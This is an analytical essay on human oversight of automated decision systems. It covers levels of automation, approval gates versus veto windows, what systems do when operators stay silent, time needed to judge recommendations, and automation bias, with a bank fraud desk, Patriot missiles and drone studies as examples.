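# When decision support becomes autonomous action despite human approval

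## What separates a tool that advises from a system that acts?

A decision-support system is a computer tool that gives a person information, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the action to them. An autonomous system carries out a decision without further human input. Many systems fall between the two. Software works out what to do, and a person has to approve it or has a chance to stop it. The person is formally in charge, but their actual control depends on what they see, how long they have and what the system does if they don't respond. Engineers have been looking for good ways to describe these arrangements since at least the 1970s.

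Military writing has some of the clearest definitions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that decision-support software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging important information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, even if a person is watching and can override it. Such weapons don't need AI, and some people count landmines among them. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, it can attack at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software can hurt people only if somebody acts on it.

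Suppose a bank has software that checks every transfer and login, and each morning gives a fraud analyst a list of suspicious accounts. Next to each account is the evidence, such as a login from a new phone at 3 a.m. followed by four transfers to an account opened last week. The analyst reads this, looks up whatever else seems useful, maybe calls the customer, and decides which accounts to freeze. If the analyst does nothing, every account on the list stays open. A wrong freeze can leave an honest customer unable to pay the rent, while a missed fraud can empty someone's savings.

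*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, recommends that "decision aids", its main term for decision-support systems, give people data for making judgments "rather than commands that the user must execute". It also advises against using them when the user has too little time to act on a decision or no authority to make one. A tool used in either situation can still be called a decision aid.

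### The ten-level scale

The best-known description of the range between advice and autonomy is a ten-level scale from work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of remote submersibles, and how much of that work a computer could take over. The technology to automate all of it did not yet exist. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011), the levels were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

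In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in ten short lines. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 2 it lists all the options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a few. Approval comes in around the middle of the scale, where the exact wording matters. Johnson and colleagues reproduce that wording as follows.

| Level | Wording | What is left to the person |
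|---|---|---|
| 4 | "The computer suggests one alternative" | Choosing, and starting any action |
| 5 | "The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Saying yes or no before anything happens |
| 6 | "The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Stopping the action, or letting it go ahead |
| 7 | "The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Learning about it afterwards |

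At level 8 the computer reports what it did only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if its rules call for it. At level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the human. The FAA uses the same ten steps without the numbers. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it advises designers to stop at suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4.

Published summaries sometimes get the level numbers wrong. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a study of the explanations that self-driving cars give their drivers, groups levels 4, 5 and 6 as levels at which the automation acts only if the user approves. In the 2000 list, only level 5 fits that description. The change from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than the numbering suggests, because at level 6 the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

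The wording of level 6 has also changed over the years, and with it the time a human has to intervene. In the 1978 version, part of which Johnson and colleagues reprint, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Sheridan's 1987 version allows the human only "a restricted time to veto". That version appears in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US study of human factors in air traffic control, and the 2000 list kept the phrase.

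The original scale was meant for a narrower purpose than it later served. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision, such as whether to freeze one account. A fraud desk makes many of those decisions a day, and someone there also has to decide what counts as suspicious, which customers to call and when to unfreeze accounts. A reader would learn very little from one number for all of that. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

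Researchers still use the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted tools in which people and software agents explore data together, and found only five of the levels among them. In one tool that groups documents by topic, the agent proposes merging or splitting groups, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks accept. At the highest level the review found, the system acts by itself and then informs the human.

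### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from 1 to 10, so a system can be almost fully automatic in one and manual in another.

*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives a clear example in REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual cues from the client during coaching. It rates level 10 for gathering and analysing, and level 1 for choosing and acting. The coach has to work out what a cue means and what to do about it, perhaps by asking the client another question. The rationale is that people are good at this kind of interpretation and software is unreliable at it.

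By contrast, protection against flying into the ground has become more automated. A ground proximity warning system warns the pilot but leaves the flying to them. The automatic systems now replacing it take control if the pilot does not respond, and the same paper puts those at level 7.

Under this scheme, the fraud desk looks a lot like REsCUE. The software gathers all the information and does most of the analysis, but it doesn't freeze accounts. It is at roughly level 3 for choosing, because it narrows all the bank's accounts to a short list.

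That short list gives the software more power than a rating of 3 suggests. Johnson and colleagues ask whether the level of automation is really low if whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and the person receiving them has no other way to find out what they are. They also ask who holds the power in such a relationship. On the fraud desk, the analyst decides only about the accounts on the list, so the software in effect clears any thief it fails to flag, with no human involved. Even the purely advisory version therefore settles some cases by itself. The four functions at least help to show that this happens during the analysis, before anyone has been asked to choose.

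### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system cannot proceed until they act, and on the loop if it proceeds unless they intervene. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) calls these arrangements "approval" and "override". With approval, the subordinate (a person or a machine) submits a plan and waits. With override, the subordinate goes ahead, possibly after an agreed pause, unless the supervisor steps in. Miller concedes that the supervisor may not step in in time, and that doing so could make the system unstable. Miller treats "recommend" separately because a supervisor who receives only a recommendation still decides who will carry it out.

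Temporal, which makes software for running long, multi-step programs, gives an example of an in-the-loop system in documentation it updated in October 2026. A language model reads a user's request and proposes an action. If the action is classified as risky, the program pauses until a person approves it, for days if necessary, and cancels the action if the person refuses or a time limit runs out. Other actions run without approval. The person is therefore in the loop only for actions classified as risky, so the rule for classifying them matters a great deal.

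Being on the loop is also of little use to someone who can't override the machine. The National Research Council distinguishes a machine's autonomy, roughly how much it does after the first instruction, from its authority, the power to do things the operator cannot override. The Council's example is the software that keeps an airliner within safe limits of flight. Airbus A320 pilots can exceed those limits only by turning off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits that the crew can override.

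A person in either position may also fail to check the machine's output. A common reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept that output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. The FAA distinguishes errors of omission, where someone misses a problem when the automation fails, from errors of commission, where someone accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information.

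### Does more automation mean less human control?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ten-level scale because it runs along a single line from human control to computer automation, so more automation seems to mean less human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist who admits repeating this idea in his own textbook, thinks it has misled designers for decades. He sees the same mistake in the car industry's six levels of self-driving. He also quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which found levels of autonomy attractive as a concept but "unproductive" as the basis for a development roadmap.

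Shneiderman rates automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can be high on both. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over cuts than a bare hand would. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since nobody has time to approve its release. Piano playing is low on automation and high on control, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman places the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX in a region of excessive automation. Its designers believed it could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch it off.

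The objection seems right about surgical robots but is weaker against the middle of the scale. Levels 5 to 7 describe who can stop a particular action, and a person at level 7 has less say over it than a person at level 5. A defender of the 2000 paper could add that the four functions already allow heavy automation of one function and full human control of another, as with REsCUE. Shneiderman accepts that the functions refine the levels but thinks the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal.

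His second axis shows that a person's control can change while the numbered level stays the same. Say the fraud analyst opens the first account on Monday's list, sees that the new phone and the odd transfers fit a customer who has just moved abroad, and leaves it alone. The evidence on the next account holds up, so the analyst decides to click "freeze". On Friday the list is four times as long, and the analyst clicks "freeze" beside every name and would have done so whatever the evidence was. Friday's clicks only record the selection the software made when it drew up the list, and the analyst has become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". The bank's log records the freezes on both days in the same way, with the analyst's name, the time and the word "frozen".

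## How does a list of options become a timed request to approve or deny?

The analyst who clicks "freeze" beside every name still has some freedom. They could review an account, call the customer, or leave the list until after lunch, and no account would freeze in the meantime. Suppose thieves have been emptying accounts before the analyst gets to them, so the bank wants faster freezes. Over a year, its managers make five changes to the software, each for a sensible reason, and the analyst keeps their job throughout.

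### Five changes to the fraud desk

The bank starts by replacing the list with one recommendation at a time. The screen shows "Freeze this account" with a risk score and a one-line reason, such as "new phone, four transfers to a new account". The analyst can no longer compare accounts, as they could on Monday, and notice that one looks much worse than the rest or that nine flagged customers had just bought the same phone. They also can't see any milder measure that the software ranked lower, such as holding only the four transfers. The analyst still has to order any freeze themselves, so this is level 4 on the ten-level scale.

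Then the bank sets up the "approve" button to send the freeze order directly. Until now, the analyst wrote the order and could attach terms, such as blocking transfers abroad but allowing rent payments. Now the software writes the order, and the analyst can approve or refuse it but can't change it. This is level 5, an approval gate, where nothing happens until a person says yes.

An approval gate can offer more choices than approve or deny. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of research on flying several drones at once, describes a system in which the operator can accept the software's plan, reject it or submit a different one. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) advises that staff in nuclear power plants should be able to redirect automation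 as well as stop it. Redirecting can be harder. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a survey of airline pilots in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation were about reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. The fraud analyst has no way to reprogram anything, so if they want a smaller freeze and click "deny", the account stays fully open.

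Next, the managers add a 30-second countdown to the screen, because a thief can move money quickly. The analyst can no longer call the customer, ask a colleague, or put a strange case aside until the end of the shift. The managers may well have picked 30 seconds without asking how long a person needs to judge such a case.

With a clock, the bank also has to choose a default on silence, meaning what the software does if nobody has answered when the time runs out. There are three main options:

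- The software can drop the proposal, as Temporal's software does with risky actions. The analyst can then no longer postpone a decision, because waiting has the same effect as refusing.
- It can pass the proposal to someone else, such as a supervisor. The analyst can no longer keep a case for themselves by taking longer over it. The supervisor may have a clock too, and the last person in the chain needs a default of their own.
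- It can carry out the freeze. The analyst can no longer keep an account open by doing nothing, and a trip to the bathroom may freeze a few customers.

The third option is sometimes the right one. O'Hara and colleagues point out that people can't perform some actions reliably in the time available, and that automation may have to start a critical action, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, because the staff have failed to. Cummings and colleagues also accept automatic reactor shutdown with a chance to veto, but think this kind of automation can be dangerous in military command, where much more is uncertain and other people's intentions matter. The fraud desk seems closer to military command in this respect. A needless shutdown is expensive but leaves the reactor in a safe state, whereas a needless freeze could cause a customer to miss a rent payment.

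Finally, because the analyst has complained about countdowns interrupting them all day, the bank has the software collect forty proposals and show them together above a single "approve all" button. If the analyst doubts three of them, they have to refuse the other thirty-seven too. The bank could let them untick individual accounts, but they would still have only the same 30 seconds to find the three doubtful ones. If accounts freeze by default when the analyst doesn't respond, an analyst who is looking at another screen lets forty accounts freeze at once.

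### Gates and switches

Of the five changes, only the choice of default can turn software that waits for a person into software that acts without one. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by looking at what the person's contribution causes, rather than whether the person is "in" or "on" a loop, an image they think obscures more than it clarifies.

Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" in close to the usual way, but their distinction depends on whether a decision can take effect without the person. A person in the loop must act before a decision can take effect, while a person on the loop need not act but has some way to prevent, change or override the decision, or to change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An approval requirement is a gate because no action goes ahead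 until the person allows it. A veto window, a set time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, is a switch on a process that runs by itself.

They think levels 5 and 6 differ in kind because the person's causal role changes between the two. On the ten-level scale, that change appears as just one more increase in machine authority.

Two banks could buy the same approval screen. Both show the question "Freeze this account?", the same evidence, "approve" and "deny" buttons, and a 30-second countdown. If the analyst doesn't answer in time, the proposal lapses at one bank, but the account freezes at the other. An analyst who always answered in time could move from one bank to the other and not notice the difference for weeks.

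| Default on silence | The account if nobody answers | The button that changes the outcome | Where the analyst is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the proposal | Stays open | "Approve" | In the loop |
| Carry out the freeze | Freezes | "Deny" | On the loop |

At the first bank, which has a timed approval, clicking "deny" has the same effect on the account as not responding. At the second bank, which has a veto window, clicking "approve" at most makes the freeze happen a few seconds sooner. The second bank's log may contain thousands of approvals, but every one of those freezes would have happened without the click.

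Passing the proposal to a supervisor is harder to classify, because the definitions apply to a particular person. If the analyst doesn't respond and the supervisor then approves the freeze, the analyst's approval was, strictly speaking, not required. The natural fix is to apply the definitions to the pair. They are in the loop if the account can't freeze until one of them approves, and on the loop if it freezes once both have run out of time.

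Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if an output can't take effect without that person's endorsement, however routine the endorsement has become. Friday's analyst, who would have frozen every account whatever the evidence, therefore counts. Someone who watches a process and chooses not to object doesn't count, because the output would have been the same without them. Baum and Laux still see some value in such watching, since an attentive watcher would have stopped a bad decision.

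The person who pays attention gets the weaker label because the labels describe a person's position, not their diligence. Baum and Laux say that rubber-stamping every decision does not make someone an overseer, and they think an on-the-loop arrangement with real capacity to monitor may provide better oversight than a perfunctory approval. That seems right. An analyst who has an hour to veto each freeze and the customer's phone number probably protects customers better than one who approves forty at a time. The distinction between gate and switch covers what happens when the person does nothing, but we need a different test for whether their approval depends on the evidence.

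The classification also depends on the process. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm lane changes, so they are in the loop for those. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so they are on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, so Baum and Laux say the driver is not meaningfully on the loop at that moment. By the same reasoning, an analyst who has half a second to veto an action is not meaningfully on the loop either.

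Batch review can be hard to classify. Baum and Laux count it as on-the-loop oversight when decisions go out only after the review, because the reviewer can step in before anything takes effect. But if the batch can't go out without the reviewer's signature, their own rule about mandatory sign-offs makes the review a gate. The difference shows when the reviewer is absent. If the analyst goes home sick on Friday and the forty accounts in that day's batch are still open on Monday, the review was a gate.

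### What happened when researchers compared approval with veto

Human-factors researchers had been studying the two arrangements for years, usually calling an approval gate "management by consent" and a veto window "management by exception". But "by exception" has several meanings. Cummings and colleagues use it for automation that makes its own decision and leaves the operator only a chance to veto. O'Hara and colleagues use "operation by exception" for automation that runs a plant on its own except in certain situations, when operators must approve critical decisions, so it includes an approval gate. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, use the phrase for plans to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions. Someone who reads "by exception" in a product description still has to ask what the system does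 if the operator doesn't respond.

When Olson and Sarter surveyed airline pilots in 1998, most preferred the automation to wait for their consent under normal circumstances, because it gave them more control. They preferred management by exception, in which the automation goes ahead unless the pilot intervenes, when they were short of time, had a high workload, or faced a task that was very complex or not very critical. A default matters most when pilots are short of time.

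*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) then tested how well consent works by asking 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions, called clearances, from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance was fine but the aircraft's automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, so they let the automation take actions they should have refused. They were worst at spotting faulty implementation, and most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

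Olson's 2001 review of cockpit automation gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent, because the designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control expects the pilot to keep to those limits. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings they expect to change, so they often don't notice the deletion.

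Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which software that loaded clearances automatically caused a related problem. Pilots using it were less aware of what the aircraft was doing and less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude higher than their current one. The aircraft then climbed, and some pilots lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. An analyst on the fraud desk could easily make a similar mistake, checking carefully whether a customer's account should be frozen but not noticing that the order also covers an account the customer shares with a parent.

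*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, reports that low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts, as did high trust in air traffic control. Olson and Sarter attributed the difficulties to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' trouble predicting what it would do next. Their experiment shows that an approval step can fail even when professionals do the approving. It doesn't show whether a veto window would have been worse, because all the pilots were working by consent.

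In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Participants hunted for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, and the study also varied the reliability of the decision aid. Overall, under management by consent, participants destroyed the most targets per missile fired, their drones took the least damage, and they had the best awareness of the situation. Manual control came second on awareness, and management by exception came last.

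When the aid was right 95 percent of the time, though, participants found consent more work than exception because they kept double-checking. That checking is the purpose of an approval step meant to catch errors, but a manager who wants one person to handle more drones might see the extra work as a reason to switch to vetoes.

In a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues, participants controlled two or four drones while software proposed new routes and identified targets. The software either waited for consent or went ahead after a set time unless the operator overruled it. Consent no longer gave significantly better performance, but this result is hard to interpret because participants hardly used the automation in either condition. When the software could go ahead without consent, participants felt more overloaded as time pressure rose, whereas their workload stayed about the same when it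 had to wait. This is the opposite of what one would expect if vetoes save effort. Cummings and colleagues cite both this experiment and the 2002 one as showing that consent is superior, but only the 2002 one really supports this.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports the strongest result in favour of vetoes. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in half an hour. Everyone did this twice, once with 7 unexpected changes to the plan and once with 13. Each person used one of four kinds of software, corresponding to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the ten-level scale, so only three people used each kind.

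At level 6, the software armed and fired each drone's weapon by itself once the rules allowed it. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box showed the target, the planned action and a countdown, and the operator could veto the action. At the other levels, the operator had to arm and fire by hand within short time windows. Orders to spare a target arrived with a sound in a separate message window.

The veto group had the best overall performance, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busier session, it scored significantly higher than the level 4 group, which got warnings about busy periods and advice on how to spread out the work. The level 4 group became absorbed in rearranging the whole schedule. But the veto group did not do significantly better than the two groups with the least automation.

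Across 24 sessions, the participants destroyed eight targets that they had been told to spare, seven of them in the busier session. The manual group destroyed the most, and the veto group destroyed more than the groups at levels 2 and 4, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues think that the veto group had become complacent about firing and let the computer fire without watching it closely. Its members still replanned routes readily, perhaps because they saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's.

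The three people in that group correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of those. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues read this as a sign that the participants understood the situation well. Counting only uses of the veto box would have missed more than half of the cancellations.

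This experiment can't show whether approval or veto is better, because nobody in it used an approval gate. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 because they considered it similar to levels 4 and 6. If Baum and Laux are right, approval against veto was the most important comparison to make. Level 6 also relieved people of all arming and firing, so its good results may have come from their lighter workload rather than from the veto. A fairer test would give two groups the same proposals, the same screen and the same 30 seconds, and change only what happens when the time runs out.

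These experiments give some support to requiring approval rather than allowing a veto when a person has up to four machines to watch and enough time to check, but much less when time is short. Cummings and colleagues describe a drone project that suggests how approval can lose its advantage. Dunlap and colleagues built a consent system for supervising several armed drones and found that operators had got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct. At higher levels of automation, the operators attacked more things that were not targets.

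### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has both arrangements. The crew has to order a launch in manual mode, while in automatic mode the system launches unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

According to Cummings and colleagues, Patriot would carry out its solution unless operators vetoed it within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators admitted that they lacked training in a very complex system. Cummings and colleagues see the shootdowns as a case of automation bias. They cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable, and they are not surprised that crews under the stress of combat did not use their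 veto.

The argument is that people who approve bad proposals will also fail to veto them. This is plausible, since someone who will click "yes" to a mistake will presumably also let one proceed by doing nothing. But the remedies differ, because someone who approves too readily needs better evidence or a reason to doubt, while someone who runs out of time may already have doubts and need only a longer countdown or a different default.

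It therefore matters which mode the launchers were in during each shootdown, but this account has too little detail to establish that. It covers both shootdowns in a few sentences, gives a single figure of 15 seconds for both, and wrongly dates the war to 2004. Mitchell and colleagues give the same date and say only that crews often run Patriot in modes corresponding to level 6. They also use Patriot as an example of errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action. That description fits a crew that orders a launch against a friendly aircraft, but not one that lets a veto window run out, because that crew has taken no action.

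In manual mode, a crew that can't make sense of its screen can hold its fire. But if the object on the radar is a real missile, the crew and the people they are protecting may be killed within seconds. That risk is the best argument for automatic mode, and it resembles the argument for shutting down a reactor without waiting for the staff. When the computer is wrong in automatic mode, though, the crew has about 15 seconds to recognize the mistake using the same system's displays, and if they are still unsure when the time runs out, the system fires.

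## How long does a person need to judge a recommendation?

Whether 15 seconds is enough for a Patriot crew depends on what they have to do in that time. Pressing a button takes a second or two, but working out whether an object on the radar is a missile or a friendly jet takes longer, and how much longer depends on what the crew knew before the countdown began.

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used model has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how people build this awareness.

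The fraud analyst can click "freeze" without reaching any of the three levels. At the first level, they see a new phone and four transfers. At the second, they realise that these could point to a thief or to a customer who has just moved abroad. At the third, they work out that a freeze would stop tomorrow's rent payment, but that the rest of the money could be gone in a minute without one.

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of the times involved, because these cars sometimes have to hand control back to a driver who has been doing something else. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers looked up about half a second after the warning, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. Other experiments suggest that a driver's control of the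 car can take 20 or even 40 seconds to settle fully, so drivers can look ready long before they are able to drive normally.

Drivers also differ a lot in how long they need to take back control. According to Claims Journal (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency, and that those busy with another task took longer. If a designer allows only the average time, many drivers won't have enough.

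Even 25.7 seconds covers only taking over, not checking whether a claim is true. A driver can see the road directly, whereas an analyst sees a risk score and a one-line reason, both produced by the software they are supposed to be checking. The analyst can read these in a few seconds, but finding out whether the customer really has moved abroad requires evidence from somewhere else, such as a phone call, which can take minutes. An analyst with plenty of time to read a recommendation may therefore have no time to check it before the deadline.

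### A five-second minimum for lethal force

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to set a minimum time between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. Her 2026 article for ARI, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, proposes at least five seconds.

Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose screen shows a fast attack boat closing on a carrier group, with a confidence score of 94 percent. The officer can authorise a strike at once. She has time to read the score, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 percent, whether an intercepted signal came from the boat in the picture, or whether the software's training data included that kind of hull.

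Viteznik bases the five-second figure on three other numbers. With less than about three seconds, drivers taking over from automation can't build even minimal situation awareness. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. In combat studies, delays of about ten seconds made people significantly worse at telling friends from enemies, which Viteznik takes as the point where waiting starts to do real harm.

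The five-second minimum would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying rockets and missiles within milliseconds. Under ARI's full report, published in April 2026, operational commanders could also waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. They could require more time where there were many civilians or the target was especially ambiguous.

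The proposal also needs to specify what the weapon does if nobody responds. The report says that the minimum would make "semi-autonomous" operation, in which the weapon waits for a person's approval, the norm. But a law that set only how long a person has to decide might also allow a weapon that fires after five seconds unless someone vetoes it.

### The studies behind the numbers

The driving figures come from the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which 34 people watched animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road rather than driving. The clips lasted from 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own car.

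Longer clips led to better answers, but some kinds of answer stopped improving sooner than others. Participants did about as well at counting the cars after 7 seconds, and at placing them after 12, as they did after 20. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Projecting where the cars will be next requires knowing their speeds, so the seven-second figure fits Endsley's first level much better than the third.

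Less evidence supports the three-second figure, and none of it shows that awareness begins at three seconds. In a pilot, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key once they would have felt safe taking over. The minimum was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, participants placed cars in the correct lanes more accurately after three seconds than after one, but more time didn't improve their accuracy significantly.

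Lu and colleagues say their results may underestimate the time people need, because the traffic was simple, the participants came from an engineering university, and none of them had to switch from another task. The time needed varied so much with the traffic that Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general figure. Participants who felt short of time didn't necessarily do worse, so asking operators whether they have enough time may not be a reliable test.

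*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) suggests a higher minimum. This simulator study compared warnings given 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers in the study needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout.

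The ten-second figure comes from a different kind of experiment, reported in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). Twenty-four people each played an infantry soldier who had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could call up a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots showed where those soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Players shot significantly more friends in these rounds, even when they knew about the lag, but they still hit more than 90 percent of the enemies.

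This experiment shows that old information does harm, but it can't show that a ten-second pause does, because nobody in it had to wait before firing. If the officer's display keeps updating during a pause, she gets ten seconds of new information about the boat. A pause would cause the problem Bryant and Smith found only if the display lagged or froze. They also call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", although earlier military exercises had used that figure as a target for timely updates.

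### Would five seconds help?

The naval officer's task is much less like driving than Viteznik's argument requires. In five seconds she could read more of the screen, but she probably could not trace the signal to the boat, and she certainly could not find out what was in the training data. Her approval seemed empty because she could not check either of these.

Viteznik concedes that less than ten seconds was not enough for the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown, and that a five-second minimum would not have fixed this. ARI's report makes the stronger claim that an operator with ten seconds or less "cannot cognitively process and override a recommendation", but it also places five seconds at the lower end of the range in which human judgment is possible. These two claims seem incompatible unless the Patriot crew's task was unusually difficult.

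A better defence of the five-second minimum is that it is necessary but not sufficient. The report says this, and adds that operators need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it, but none of these help someone who has only half a second to decide. The risk is that a manufacturer will build in a window of only five seconds because the law requires no more.

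Opponents can argue that any minimum delay gives an advantage to an enemy without one. If China or Russia fields weapons that react at machine speed, an American crew that has to wait five seconds could be killed before the wait ends. Viteznik accepts that the minimum would be a disadvantage there, but points out that American systems already work with communication delays and that even fast systems such as Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. This reply is only partly convincing, because the new delay could add to the existing ones.

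The exemptions and waivers are a stronger reply. Cowen and Williams (2021) suggest a similar compromise in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre about hypersonic weapons, which leave defenders very little time. They prefer designs that require the operator's consent, because this keeps the operator engaged, but make an exception when there is almost no time left.

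Both compromises are difficult because a five-second wait does the most harm in the fastest engagements, which commanders are also most likely to exempt. When staff spend hours choosing a building to bomb, the wait does almost no harm, but it is far too short to check the intelligence. The minimum would matter most between these extremes, where a crew has time to wait but the system lets them approve an attack instantly. It would also make commanders justify each exception, which may be more useful than the wait itself.

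### One analyst and 300 cases

A minimum window for each recommendation doesn't limit how many recommendations one person receives. Suppose the fraud analyst needs 30 seconds to judge a case, and so can judge at most 120 an hour. The software proposes 300 freezes in an hour, each with a 60-second window, which is twice as long as the analyst needs. On average, five proposals arrive every minute. The analyst judges two, and the windows for the other three close before the analyst can judge them.

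Over the hour, at least 180 proposals lapse without anyone looking at them. If the software drops them, 180 accounts stay open, and thieves may be emptying some of them. If it carries them out, 180 accounts freeze without review. Those are 60 percent of all freezes if the analyst approves all 120 cases they see, and 64 percent (180 of 280) if the analyst refuses 20.

If *n* proposals arrive in an hour, each takes *s* seconds to judge, and one person can't judge them all in that hour, the share that nobody sees is at least 1 − 3,600/(*n* × *s*). The true share is usually higher because proposals come in bursts. The analyst may have no cases at 9:10 and forty at 9:15.

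Doubling the window to two minutes would hardly help. Proposals would wait longer in the queue, but the analyst would still judge only 120 an hour. Judging all 300 properly takes two and a half hours of work, so the bank would need three analysts, or software that flags fewer accounts.

The analyst could instead work faster, but clearing all 300 cases would leave 12 seconds for each, including the time to click and load the next one. The "approve all" button showed forty accounts on the screen for 30 seconds, which gave the analyst three quarters of a second per account. Even that would comply with a rule like Viteznik's, because 30 seconds passed before any account was frozen.

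### Does time pressure make people follow the machine?

An analyst who cuts their time per case from 30 seconds to 12 may also judge differently. According to ARI's report, automation bias worsens when people have less time to decide. Recent experiments support part of this claim.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

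Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of pairs after two seconds of viewing, and on 14.8 percent after ten. Much of this extra reliance was reasonable, because people who had only two seconds made more mistakes, so a system that was usually right disagreed with them more often. The system's help raised their overall accuracy from 65 to 79 percent. That was still well below what the system would have scored alone, because they also rejected some of its correct answers.

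When the system was wrong, participants often gave up a correct answer to agree with it. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 percent after two seconds of viewing and by 31 percent after ten. But Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of time pressure on how many system errors people accepted. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The photos also disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look at them again.

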